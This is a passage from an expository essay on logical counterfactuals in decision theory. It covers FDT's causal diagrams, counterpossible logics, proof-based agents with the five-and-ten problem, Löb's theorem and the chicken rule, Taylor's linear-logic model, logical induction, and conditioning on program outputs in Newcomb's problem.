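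Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the formula for FDT has weaker philosophical foundations than the one for CDT. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to discover the arrows that lead from a logical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT and say it may not be possible to fill it within Pearl's framework. Experiments are of little help here. A gardener can water one bed and not another to see whether water makes a difference, but nobody can make 6 an odd number and watch what the last-digit program does.

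They had hoped to avoid the diagram with an earlier version of their formula, which uses an operation called "true". This operation would take any sentence of logic or mathematics and adjust the agent's beliefs to a scenario where that sentence holds. They could not define it, so they require the agent to start with a diagram that already has the right arrows. They also mention conditioning on the function's output, but point out that no formal definition of conditional probability worked for false logical sentences.

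Their main reply is that the agent only has to answer a narrow class of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. They think this may be easier than giving a complete theory of impossible suppositions, and they note that people are fairly good at recognizing when others are predicting them and taking this into account.

The reply is convincing when the connection is there by design. If an engineer installs the same file on two machines, or a predictor runs the agent's code to make her forecast, it is fairly clear where the arrow goes. But the owner of the dividing program cannot say how another player's act would change with her program's output, and that question is also in the narrow class. Restricting the questions removes the most exotic ones, but we still have to decide which programs belong together.

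### Whether a machine computes one function or another

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a more basic objection in an online essay, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He doubts FDT's assumption that there is a fact about which function a physical process computes.

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would omit it and omits it wherever ours would show it. For 2 + 3, ours shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, it computes the sum, as ours does. The foreign calculator is physically the same in either case. He concludes that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret their outputs, which seems an odd thing for the right decision to depend on.

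Yudkowsky and Soares had already said that they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is. They speak of a shared function to keep the explanation simple, and could have said instead that the two decision makers depend on each other. An agent reasoning about the calculators therefore doesn't have to decide whether they compute the same function. It only needs to know that whenever ours shows 5, the foreign one shows −5.

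This reply should allow only translations that people could write down before they know the outputs. If we could invent the translation after seeing the results, we could match any process with any other, for example by pairing the positions of a clock's hands with the successive outputs of a chess program. The rule about minus signs can be written down in advance, so MacAskill's calculator example is a weak objection to FDT.

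But a reliable translation only lets an agent infer one program's actual output from the other's. Everyone agrees that someone who sees "cooperate" from the dividing program can infer "cooperate" from the last-digit program. The translation does not settle the disputed question of what the last-digit program would have returned if the dividing program had returned something it cannot return.

### Whether an impossible supposition can be informative

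Perhaps the diagrams are hard to draw because there is nothing for them to represent. If every claim about what would follow from an impossibility is equally true, looking for the right arrows makes no sense.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example that suggests otherwise. P = NP is the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts expect it to be false, but no one has proved it either way. If it were true, and the methods for solving these problems were fast enough to use, much of the encryption that protects the internet would fail. If someone proved P = NP false, the statement "If P = NP had been true, internet encryption would have failed" would still seem right, even though it supposes something known to be impossible.

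The standard analysis of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973, does not allow for this, because it makes every counterpossible true. "If P = NP had been true, internet encryption would have been unbreakable" would be true, and so would the claim that encryption would have failed. If both copies in the prisoner's dilemma actually cooperate, then on this analysis it is true both that the agent would have won $1 had the function returned "defect" and that it would have won $3.

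The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this result. He argues that it belongs to a simple and powerful logic of counterfactuals, in which anything that follows logically from a supposition would have been true if the supposition had been, even if the supposition is impossible. In his view, people who feel that some of these statements are false are mistakenly applying habits of reasoning that work well for ordinary suppositions. If Williamson is right, a decision maker can't use this logic to compare an action with one that her program provably does not take, so she needs some other kind of supposition.

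Other philosophers think that some counterpossibles are false. Francesco Berto, Rohan French, Graham Priest and David Ripley defended this view against Williamson in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2018). A common way to develop the view is to add impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things could not be. A description need not include everything that follows from it, so it can contain a contradiction without containing every other sentence.

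Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997 that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. Under this condition, impossible worlds have no effect on ordinary counterfactuals, because the closest world in which the road was dry is always a possible one. French later partly answered the worry about losing logical strength. Huang and Wen (2026) report in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* that he proved every theorem of the standard logic remains a theorem of the new one when translated to include the condition that the supposition is possible.

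Impossible worlds let a decision maker state her problem precisely. In one such world the shared function returns "defect" and both copies defect, while in another it returns "defect" but only the agent defects. If the world where both defect is closer, the agent should cooperate, and if the other is closer, it should defect. Nolan's condition ranks possible worlds above impossible ones but does not rank these two, so the decision maker has to rank them herself. The owner of the dividing program faced the same choice when she drew her diagram.

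### Impossible suppositions in computability theory

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, gives the theory of relative computability as a field in which experts already tell true counterpossibles from false ones. This branch of mathematics compares problems that no algorithm can solve. A textbook by the mathematician Martin Davis introduces the subject with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?"

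Three of these problems appear in Jenny's main examples:

- The validity problem is to tell which sentences of a standard formal logic are true under every interpretation.
- The halting problem is to tell which programs eventually stop on a given input.
- The problem of arithmetical truth is to tell which sentences about whole numbers are true.

According to the theory, if an algorithm could solve the validity problem, then an algorithm could also solve the halting problem. But it is false that if an algorithm could solve the validity problem, then one could also solve the problem of arithmetical truth. Both statements have the same supposition, which Jenny argues is truly impossible and not just beyond present technology or the laws of physics. Algorithms are abstract objects, so they either exist necessarily or could not exist, and no algorithm solves the validity problem.

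Mathematicians prove these results using an imaginary machine that Turing introduced in 1939. It is an ordinary computer connected to an "oracle", a device that holds the correct answer to every question about one problem. Suppose the oracle holds the answers to the validity problem, and we want to know whether some program stops. We can write a sentence of logic that is valid if and only if the program stops, and then use the oracle to check whether the sentence is valid. No similar procedure turns the oracle's answers into answers about arithmetical truth.

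The standard analysis would make both of Jenny's statements true. If that analysis were right and we took the textbooks' wording literally, every problem would be reducible to every unsolvable one, and the theory would have no subject of its own. Jenny thinks philosophers should be humble enough to revise their account of counterfactuals rather than tell an established science that it has nothing to study.

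A defender of the standard analysis could answer that the mathematicians are really talking about oracles. Supposing that a machine has an oracle is consistent, and the proofs need nothing more. Jenny replies that this changes the subject. Even a god who knew all the answers to the validity problem would not have an algorithm for it, and the textbook claims are about what would follow if there were an algorithm. He may be right about what those claims mean. But the oracle makes the answers definite, because it fixes what changes (the machine gets one new device) and what stays the same (everything else about it). Jenny's own account uses this structure, because his ranking of impossible worlds comes directly from the mathematical theory.

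A decision maker could try to apply the method to the game between copies by replacing the shared function in both players with a device that returns "defect", leaving everything else alone, and running the game. Both players would defect and win $1, as in Soares and Fallenstein's diagram. But the method depends on how the programs are written. The last-digit program does not use the dividing program, so replacing the dividing program with a device would not change the last-digit program's answer on 6. The altered players also have different code from the originals, so she would no longer be keeping the code fixed.

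### Separating kinds of impossibility

Huang and Wen object that theories of impossible worlds usually treat all impossibilities alike. Many philosophers hold that gold could not have had any atomic number other than 79. Still, we seem able to suppose that it had atomic number 50 and reason normally from there, concluding, for instance, that it would still have been a metal. A theory that assigns this case to worlds without logical rules cannot explain that reasoning.

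Their logic therefore divides worlds into three tiers:

- Possible worlds in the full sense, such as one in which you missed the bus this morning.
- Worlds that obey classical logic but break some deeper necessity, such as one in which gold has atomic number 50.
- Anti-logical worlds, in which the laws of logic themselves can fail.

A rule selects the worlds in which to evaluate each supposition, and it must choose them from the least remote tier that contains suitable worlds. If you had missed the bus, gold would still have had atomic number 79, because the rule selects only fully possible worlds for that supposition. In anti-logical worlds, the truth value of one sentence need not fit with that of any other, so "It is raining" can be true while "It is raining or snowing" is false.

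In the basic version of the logic, the rule may select no world for an impossible supposition, which makes every conclusion true, as in the standard analysis. A stronger version, SCP1, requires the rule to select at least one world. Huang and Wen prove that both versions are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is valid.

To use this logic, a decision maker must first choose a tier for the supposition that her program returns "defect" when it actually returns "cooperate". Huang and Wen place "Hobbes squared the circle" among the logical impossibilities, which suggests that a false result of a computation belongs there too. In that tier, the claim that she would have won $3 can be false, so the logic avoids the triviality of the standard analysis. But it doesn't let her work out what she would have won, because a selected world can contain both "The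 function returns 'defect'" and "If the function returns 'defect', the other copy defects" without containing "The other copy defects".

She could instead treat arithmetic as one of the deeper necessities and place the supposition in the middle tier. Classical logic would then hold, and she could conclude that the other copy defects, provided that the link between the two copies still exists in the selected worlds. But necessary truths of this kind can fail in the middle tier, so the logic does not guarantee the link. At least one step in the program's calculation must also be false there, since otherwise the function would return "cooperate", and the logic does not determine which one.

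## Deriving the consequences of an action by proof

The owner of the dividing program had to decide for herself which other facts would change with its output. Some decision theorists have tried to settle this by formal proof instead. Their agent has access to its own source code and that of its environment. Before acting, it searches for proofs of what follows from each action, then takes the action with the best proved result.

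The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described this method in an online essay, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, building on ideas of Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The surroundings are a program U, which returns the agent's winnings. The agent is a program A, which U runs whenever the winnings depend on what the agent does. For each action a, the agent looks for an amount u for which it can prove this sentence:

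if A() = a, then U() = u

The "if" is the material conditional, so the sentence is true whenever A returns something other than a. The brackets are empty because neither program takes input. *Controlling Constant Programs*, another essay on the method, says it may seem counterintuitive that an agent can control a program whose output is already fixed.

In the game between two copies, U runs A twice and works out the payoff. U's code implies that the agent wins $2 if A returns "cooperate" and $1 if A returns "defect". The agent proves both and cooperates. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because it already accounts for them when it proves what the outcome would be. If the other player had different code that provably always gave the same answer, the agent could prove that too and would still cooperate.

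### A choice between $5 and $10

The method can fail even when no copies or predictors are involved. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the problem as two short programs, which look like this in plain language:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

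A():
    for a long but limited time, look for a proof of
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        with x and y chosen from 0, 5 and 10
    if there is a proof with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

If this agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. This is surprising because the $5 bill is worth 5 and the $10 bill is worth 10, so it is hard to see how the agent could prove anything in which x is greater than y.

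The explanation depends on a result that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove such a statement only for the sentences it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect a good system to prove it for every sentence. For example, Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2" unless it can prove that 1 = 2.

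Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The proof that the agent takes $5 goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, because P has 5 for x and 0 for y. The agent returns 5.
3. U returns whatever A returns, so U() = 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
4. Since A returns 5, it does not return 10. The second half of P, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", is therefore true as well, because its condition is false.
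5. Both halves of P are true. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only logic and the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. The agent finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5.

The argument looks circular at line 4, where the $10 bill is worth nothing because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because the $10 bill is worth nothing. Löb's theorem makes this reasoning valid. The theorem's condition usually fails for a sentence that has no independent support, but it holds here because the agent's reaction to a proof of P makes P true.

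Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its conclusion about the $10 bill is a spurious counterfactual, a useless material conditional that is true only because the agent does not take that action. The agent cannot correct the error by thinking longer, because its logic contains no mistake. Experience will not help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would get.

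### Some quick fixes that fail

The program treats the two bills differently, since it takes the $5 if it finds a certain proof and the $10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that this is slightly unfair. The agent could instead look for any proof of what both bills are worth, and take the bill that is worth more according to the first proof it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true values can be proved in very few steps from the code of U.

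However, this depends on U being simple. If we replace U with a long, convoluted program that provably returns the same results, the genuine proof has to cover all of that code, while the spurious proof hardly gets longer. According to *Embedded Agency*, the spurious proof will then be the shortest.

A reader of Slepnev's work suggested a related test, which would reject a conditional if its shortest proof works by proving that its condition is false. Slepnev replied that someone could make the test give the wrong answer by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

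Another idea is to replace A with a program that always takes the $10 and see what U returns. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, agrees that this would give the right values in a problem this simple. But he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by reasoning, without being given a list of where the copies are. If such an agent replaced only the copy it knew about, it would treat the others as fixed, as a CDT agent does.

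One could also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and presents two alternatives that avoid the problem. Most work on proof-based agents keeps ordinary logic and changes the agent's program.

### The chicken rule

Nesov's repair is a rule that the agent applies before it compares actions. If it can prove that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. He states the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Decision theorists call this the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe.

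Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds the rule into an agent for updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device like Turing's, which tells it whether any given sentence is provable. Its program has three steps:

1. If the system proves that A() is not a, for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find an amount u such that the system proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If there is no such proof for some action, give up.
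3. Return the action with the highest amount.

In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove from U's code that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10 bill. Suppose the system could also prove that the agent gets nothing if it takes the bill. U cannot return both 10 and 0, so the system could prove that the agent does not take the $10. At step 1 the agent would then take it, making the proved statement false. This cannot happen if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The agent therefore finds only the genuine values and takes the $10.

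The rule blocks the earlier proof at line 2. A proof of P would now lead the agent to take the $10 and win $10, which would make P false, so the system cannot prove that if P is provable, then P is true.

Slepnev applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. U runs A once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to find out which boxes the agent takes. This code implies that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If the system proved any other amount for either action, it could prove that the agent does not take that action, and the chicken rule would make that conclusion false. The agent takes one box, as a follower of FDT would, without anyone having to draw FDT's diagram.

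At step 1 of the rule, the agent must establish that no proof of a certain kind exists, however long, and no real program can do this in general. Without an oracle, the agent would have to stop searching at some maximum proof length. An earlier formulation did this, and Slepnev objected that the limit is arbitrary and cannot be derived from the problem.

Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. An agent that cares only about its winnings has no obvious reason to take an action just because it has proved that it won't.

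The guarantee also depends entirely on the axioms. If an error in them let the system prove that the agent will not walk off a roof, the agent would walk off it without considering the consequences. Taylor accepts that the Troll Bridge problem, which a later section describes, causes trouble for agents that use the rule.

Finally, the rule is hard to adapt to an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. The closest equivalent is to immediately take any action with probability zero. Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this rule may raise the action's probability only from zero to an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number.

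### Asking about the best outcome first

Benson-Tilsen investigated whether a suitable order of search could protect the agent without the chicken rule. His agent also has an oracle. For each action, it goes through a list of possible winnings in a fixed order, asks whether it can prove that the action leads to each amount, and records the first amount for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded amount. The lists are part of the agent's code, so it knows their order.

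Such an agent always records either the true amount or the first amount on the list. The true amount is provable from the code of U. If a different amount is also provable, together they imply that the agent does not take the action. Every conditional about that action is then provable, so the oracle has already answered yes to the first question.

Knowing the order is not enough to protect the agent, and some orders make matters worse. Suppose the list for the $10 bill begins with $0 and the list for the $5 bill begins with $5:

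1. Suppose the system can prove that the agent does not take the $10.
2. Then every conditional about taking the $10 is provable, so the agent records $0 for it.
3. For the $5 bill, the agent records $5, which is both the true amount and the first on the list.
4. The agent takes the $5, since $5 is more than $0, and so it does not take the $10.
5. The system can prove all this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that the agent does not take the $10.

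The agent gets $5, and would even if the other option paid a million dollars. Step 2 works only because the system can prove which question the agent asks first. An agent that doesn't know its search order can know that a spurious proof exists without being able to show that it will find that proof before the genuine one.

Now suppose that both lists begin with $1,000, which is more than U can pay. If the system could prove that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would record $1,000 for it. It would then take the $10, unless it had also recorded $1,000 for the $5, in which case the system must have proved that it does not take the $5 either. Either way, the agent would take a bill that the system had proved it would not take. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so the agent records the true amounts and takes the $10.

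This is the chicken rule in another form, since a proof that the agent will not take an action makes that action look best to the agent. Benson-Tilsen shows that for agents of this kind, this is the only way to guarantee the best result. If any list begins below the best possible outcome, the agent will in some cases reject the action whose list begins lowest, however good that action's outcome would be. He later extended the result to a wider class of agents that use an oracle. If such an agent always reaches a decision and does as well as possible in every simple problem, it must play chicken with its actions one after another.

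Soares and Fallenstein use an order of this kind in their proof-based method. The agent starts with the best outcome, checks whether any action provably leads to it, and moves to the next best outcome if none does. In the game between copies, the agent finds no proof that either action leads to $3. It then moves to $2, proves that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates.

The order protects the agent only when it is evaluating its own program. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns "Low" when "High" is worth 3, "Med" is worth 2 and "Low" is worth 1. Suppose we use their method to find the best action for this program, and it checks "Med" before "High". It can prove that the program never returns "Med", so it can also prove that "Med" would lead to 3, and it recommends "Med". The owner of the delivery cart would have the same problem if she used the method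 to work out how many minutes a left turn at junction 3 would have saved. She can prove that the cart's program returns "right" there, and finding that proof will not make the cart turn left.

Even for an agent's own choices, the method requires proving exactly what each action leads to. Soares and Fallenstein note that this is a problem when the outcome depends on chance. It is also a problem when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do, because the formal system may then be too weak to prove what the outcome is.

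### Counterfactual nonrealism

The proof method is based on counterfactual nonrealism, which Taylor describes in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, the essay that introduced the robot. A nonrealist denies that there are facts about untaken actions. The agent can still choose, because it doesn't know what it will do before it acts, so several actions are open from its point of view. It can work out what follows if it takes each one and choose the action with the highest guaranteed payoff.

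Taylor describes the agent's conditionals as ephemeral. Before the choice, the agent could prove "if I take the $5, I get $5" but not "if I take the $5, I get a million dollars". Once it has worked out that it takes the $10, every conditional that starts with "if I take the $5" is true, including the second one.

In the discussion of Taylor's essay, one reader objected that material conditionals are informative only when the supposition is consistent. Taylor replied that an agent can be uncertain about its own action, and that some of the possibilities it considers may be inconsistent in ways it cannot discover before it decides. It is enough that the agent cannot rule these possibilities out.

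Slepnev's agent fits this description in an unusual way. It has an oracle, so it is not short of time, but the chicken rule prevents its formal system from proving which action it takes. We can work out that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem because we assume that the system is sound, which the system cannot prove. The action is therefore open for the agent but not for us. Taylor regarded it as a drawback that the verdict on an action can depend on who is judging.

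The agent that takes the $5 is a problem for nonrealists. Everything it has proved is true, including "if I take the $10, I get nothing", so if there is no fact about what taking the $10 would have brought, it is hard to say what the agent got wrong. A nonrealist can answer that an agent with the chicken rule gets $10 in this problem and an agent without it gets $5. These are ordinary facts about programs, and they show which program is better to have. They do not show that this particular agent would have got $10 by choosing differently, but a nonrealist does not think there is any such fact.

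Demski doubts that material conditionals are the best way to put nonrealism into practice. He thinks the agent would follow the view more faithfully by using conditional beliefs, asking what it would expect if it learned that it takes a certain action.

### A model in which acting uses up the starting state

In a later essay, Taylor set out the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, which treats statements as resources. Using a premise in linear logic normally consumes it, whereas in ordinary logic a premise can be reused freely. For example, if a vending machine sells candy bars and gumballs for $1 each, someone with a single dollar can buy either but not both, because buying one uses up the dollar.

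Taylor treats the start of the problem as something that the agent can spend only once. Her first version has two rules:

- TakeFive turns "Start" into "End" and $5.
- TakeTen turns "Start" into "End" and $10.

The agent looks for a way to get from "Start" to "End" with as much money as possible. A proof in this logic is also a plan, since each step corresponds to something the agent can do. The best proof uses TakeTen, so the agent takes the $10.

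This version leaves out the feature that causes the trouble, which is that a program determines the agent's action. Taylor therefore adds a program M and gives the agent a token that records what it did:

| Rule | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| TakeFive | "Start" | "End", $5 and the token "I took five" |
| TakeTen | "Start" | "End", $10 and the token "I took ten" |
| MachineFive | The token "I took five" | The fact that M returns "Five" |
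| MachineTen | The token "I took ten" | The fact that M returns "Ten" |

Suppose the agent uses TakeTen. It now has $10 and the token "I took ten", and "Start" is gone, so it can no longer use TakeFive. It can then use MachineTen to learn that M returns "Ten". It could not have learned this earlier, because it gets the token only by acting.

The tokens and the facts about M are ordinary statements, so the agent can use them more than once. This matters in the game between copies, where the agent's winnings depend on what M returns in both players. If M never stops, the agent never acts or gets a token, so the model never implies that M returned anything.

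Taylor concludes that, within the logic, there cannot be both a fact about what happens if the agent takes the $5 and a fact about what happens if it takes the $10, because stating both would use "Start" twice. She adds that someone looking at the rules can still see that each of the two proofs is available. She compares the rules to a map, which can leave open more routes than anyone will travel, and the logic to the territory the map describes.

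The model fails if the agent can work out what M returns before acting. Taylor points out that this would happen if M had to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could run M for that many steps and then do the opposite. She adds that M becomes harder to predict the longer the agent deliberates, since M is the program doing the deliberating. This is a good reason to think an agent will not usually know its own choice in advance, but it does not apply to someone who examines M after M has finished, as the robot did when it ran A.

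Spurious counterfactuals can also arise in the model. Suppose the agent becomes certain, before acting, that M returns "Five". If it took the $10, it could use MachineTen to show that M returns "Ten". From this contradiction it could derive anything, including that taking the $10 pays $1,000,000. An agent that wants the highest guaranteed payoff would therefore take the $10, so it could not have been correctly certain that M returns "Five". Taylor says this is essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution.

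Demski asked what linear logic added, since the solution to the spurious counterfactual was already known and he could not see what the rest of the model achieved that another formal language could not. He had heard suggestions that linear logic might block the troublesome proofs directly, by letting an agent use the fact of its choice only once. He thought this would probably do harm in Newcomb's problem, where the agent has to use its program's output twice, once for the prediction and once for its choice. Taylor's model avoids this problem because its facts about M are reusable, but this also led Demski to think that she was using linear logic only to describe the situation.

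Taylor answered that the five-and-ten problem is difficult even without spurious counterfactuals. CDT and EDT have known problems with it, and theories such as UDT are not fully formalized and may depend on logical counterfactuals that nobody can formalize. She then compared her model with modal UDT, a version of the proof method that uses provability logic. Her model does not require an infinite search for proofs, and it handles multi-step decisions more elegantly. It also works for an agent that doesn't know its own code, although such an agent can't take account of other programs that share its code.

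Her last point was that modal UDT has the agent look for material conditionals with no explanation of why those are the right things to look for, whereas she thought each step in her model was natural. This is a fair reply to the question of what her model adds, but in making it she concedes that the model explains the existing method rather than producing better decisions.

Working on the model moved Taylor back towards nonrealism, though she said she was still not confident in it. She had favoured the proposal that the robot should imagine having different source code, but it now worried her more because it requires the environment to be a collection of deterministic universes instead of a single one. The problems with nonrealism worried her less because linear logic had given her a precise sense in which counterfactuals do and do not exist.

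## Conditioning on a model of the program that may be wrong

An agent that uses conditional beliefs, as Demski suggests, doesn't need to prove a guaranteed payoff for each action. The reader who had pointed out that programs need inputs made a similar proposal in reply to Taylor. Any conclusion about what a program would return depends on the reasoner's model of it, and the model may be wrong, just as someone using a calculator may press 2 instead of 3 or hit the equals key once too often. On this proposal, "if A returns Y on x, then Z" expresses a conditional probability:

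P(Z given A(x) = Y) = P(Z and A(x) = Y) / P(A(x) = Y)

P stands for the speaker's probabilities, based on what she has worked out about A so far. Two people can therefore give different answers without either reasoning badly, and one person's answer can change as she learns more.

Suppose a program returns "yes" if 347 times 289 exceeds 100,000, and "no" otherwise. A clerk checks the product on a calculator, types 247 instead of 347 by mistake, and gets 71,383. She is almost certain that the program returns "no". She is wrong, because the true product is 100,283, but her reasoning was sound given what she thought she had typed. If she supposes that the program returns "yes", she can conclude that she probably mistyped a number.

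The delivery cart from earlier gives a similar result. The person who had skimmed its code thought there was a 5% chance that she had swapped the two directions. When she conditions on A returning "left" on 3, she concludes that she did swap them, so she expects A to return "right" on 4. In fact A returns "left" on 4, so her answer is wrong about the program even though it follows from her beliefs.

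She can also tell the cart's owner how many minutes a left turn at junction 3 would save, which the proof method could not do. The length of the road doesn't depend on whether she misread the code, so if she estimates from her map that the turn would save six minutes, she still expects it to save six minutes given that A returns "left".

### Which sentence to condition on

An agent that plans ahead has to be careful how it expresses its plan. Suppose a room has a 50% chance of containing money, and an agent that finds money there does a happy dance half the time. The agent wants to evaluate the policy of always dancing when it finds money.

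The agent might condition on the material conditional "if there is money, I dance". This is true whenever there is no money, which has probability 1/2, and also when there is money and the agent dances, which has probability 1/4. The conditional is therefore true with probability 3/4, and there is money in only a third of those cases by probability. On learning that the conditional is true, the agent would lower its probability of money from 1/2 to 1/3, so it would treat its own plan to celebrate as evidence against there being money.

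Demski calls this the happy dance problem and concludes that agents should not condition on such sentences. The agent can instead condition on the equation A(money) = "dance". If its program is the same whether or not the room contains money, the probability of money stays at 1/2. Taylor answered that an agent deciding whether to dance should already have taken the money into account, so it can simply condition on dancing.

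### Why no contradiction arises

Someone who hasn't worked out whether A returns X or Y can't rule out either output, even though one of them contradicts A's code. To condition on A returning Y, she discards the possibilities in which A returns X and rescales the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. She never combines "A returns X" with "A returns Y", so she has no contradiction from which to derive arbitrary conclusions.

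This works only until she runs A and learns what it returns. Until then she has logical uncertainty, which standard probability theory does not allow, because it requires anyone who is certain of some premises to be certain of everything that follows from them. A reasoner who knew the code of A and obeyed this rule would already be certain of what A returns. Conditioning on the outputs of known programs therefore requires a theory of probability that allows logical uncertainty.

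### Logical induction

The best-known theory of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Taylor, Soares and Benson-Tilsen, published in 2016. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time, and it works like a market:

1. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the sentence's probability, so a price of 40 cents means 40%.
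2. Every day, a theorem prover publishes some new proofs.
3. A growing collection of simple programs, the traders, buy and sell shares according to fixed strategies. One of them might buy any share whose sentence resembles recently proved ones.
4. The method examines the traders' strategies and sets the day's prices so that, whatever turns out to be true, the traders together can gain only a tiny amount from that day's trades.

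No trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, so the prices are forced to become sensible. Suppose the prover keeps proving sentences that follow a simple pattern, but shares in the next ones still cost 60 cents. A trader could use the pattern to buy them every time and make unlimited profits. The prices must therefore approach $1, and they often do so long before the proofs appear.

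The method also handles facts that nobody has time to compute. The program in an earlier example returns "left" if the nth decimal digit of pi is even. If no fast strategy can predict the distant digits better than a coin toss, the price of "this program returns 'left' on n" will settle near 50 cents for large n.

An agent can get conditional probabilities by dividing one price by another. If "A returns Y" costs 40 cents and "A returns Y and the robot earns $10" costs 30 cents, the probability that the robot earns $10 given that A returns Y is 0.75.

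However, the guarantees only apply in the long run, and the price on any particular day may be badly wrong. The method is also far too slow to use in practice. It shows that a reasoner can have well-behaved probabilities for unproved facts, but it doesn't provide a good, timely estimate of what a particular program will return.

### Newcomb's problem with an uncertain predictor

Newcomb's problem is a good test of the proposal because the agent can be uncertain how the predictor works. Suppose she thinks that with probability q, the predictor runs her program and fills the opaque box only if it returns "one box". With probability 1 − q, the predictor instead tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill it. The agent has not yet worked out what her program returns, and she thinks her choice is no evidence about which method the predictor used.

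Let q be 0.8. If she takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so one-boxing is worth $900,000. If she takes both, the opaque box is full only if the predictor tossed the coin and it came up in her favour, which has probability 0.1. Two-boxing is therefore worth $100,000 plus the certain $1,000, or $101,000.

For other values of q, the two choices are worth:

- One box: $1,000,000 × (1 + q)/2
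- Two boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − q)/2 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000,000 × q − $1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever q, the agent's probability that the predictor runs her program, is more than 0.001.

She doesn't need to know how likely she is to take one box. If she puts this at 40%, the probability that she takes one box and finds it full is 0.36, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.9. If she puts it at 1%, she divides 0.009 by 0.01 and gets 0.9 again.

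Some errors in her model would cost her much more than others. If she believes q is 0.8 when it is 0.0005, she takes one box and loses $500 on average. If she believes q is 0.0005 when it is 0.8, she takes both boxes and loses $799,000 on average.

A follower of FDT who set the output by hand would get the same values, but would first have to decide where to draw the arrows. An agent who conditions doesn't need arrows, because her beliefs about the predictor already connect her choice with the money. Conditioning doesn't supply those beliefs, though, and if she wrongly thought the predictor always tossed a coin, it would not correct the mistake.

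### Erasing what one already knows

An agent who has worked out her choice cannot do this calculation, because one of the two actions has a probability of zero. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong proposes that she first set aside some of what she knows, until more than one action is consistent with the rest. She can then compare these actions in the usual way.

Leong thinks logical counterfactuals are more about what a person knows than about the world. In his example, two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each of them will choose A on hearing either "the other person will choose A" or "the other person will choose the same as you". The predictor tells Ann that Ben will choose A, and tells Ben that Ann will choose the same as he does. Ann now regards Ben's choice as fixed, whereas Ben thinks Ann's choice depends on his, even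 though they are in the same game and both statements are true.

To see how erasing works, suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. The agent sees the money. The only action consistent with what he sees is taking one box, so strictly speaking he has nothing to decide. Leong's method goes as follows:

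1. Erase the agent's knowledge of which action he will take.
2. Erase the fact that the box is full as well, because he could work out his action from it.
3. List the consistent possibilities that remain. In one of them, he is an agent who takes one box, sees it full and gets $1,000,000. In the other, he is an agent who takes both, sees the large box empty and gets $1,000.
4. Choose the better one, which is taking one box.

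The predictor has to know what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, but no two-boxer can ever see one. Leong's solution is for the predictor to run the agent's program on an input that represents a full box. It is consistent to ask what the program would do with this input, even though the agent never receives it.

Someone who has just seen $1,000,000 might object that he wanted to know what to do now, while the method tells him which kind of person does best in the game as a whole. Leong accepts that the question has changed. He thinks it natural to broaden our concern from the agent who sees the money to the agent at the end of the problem, whatever he saw.

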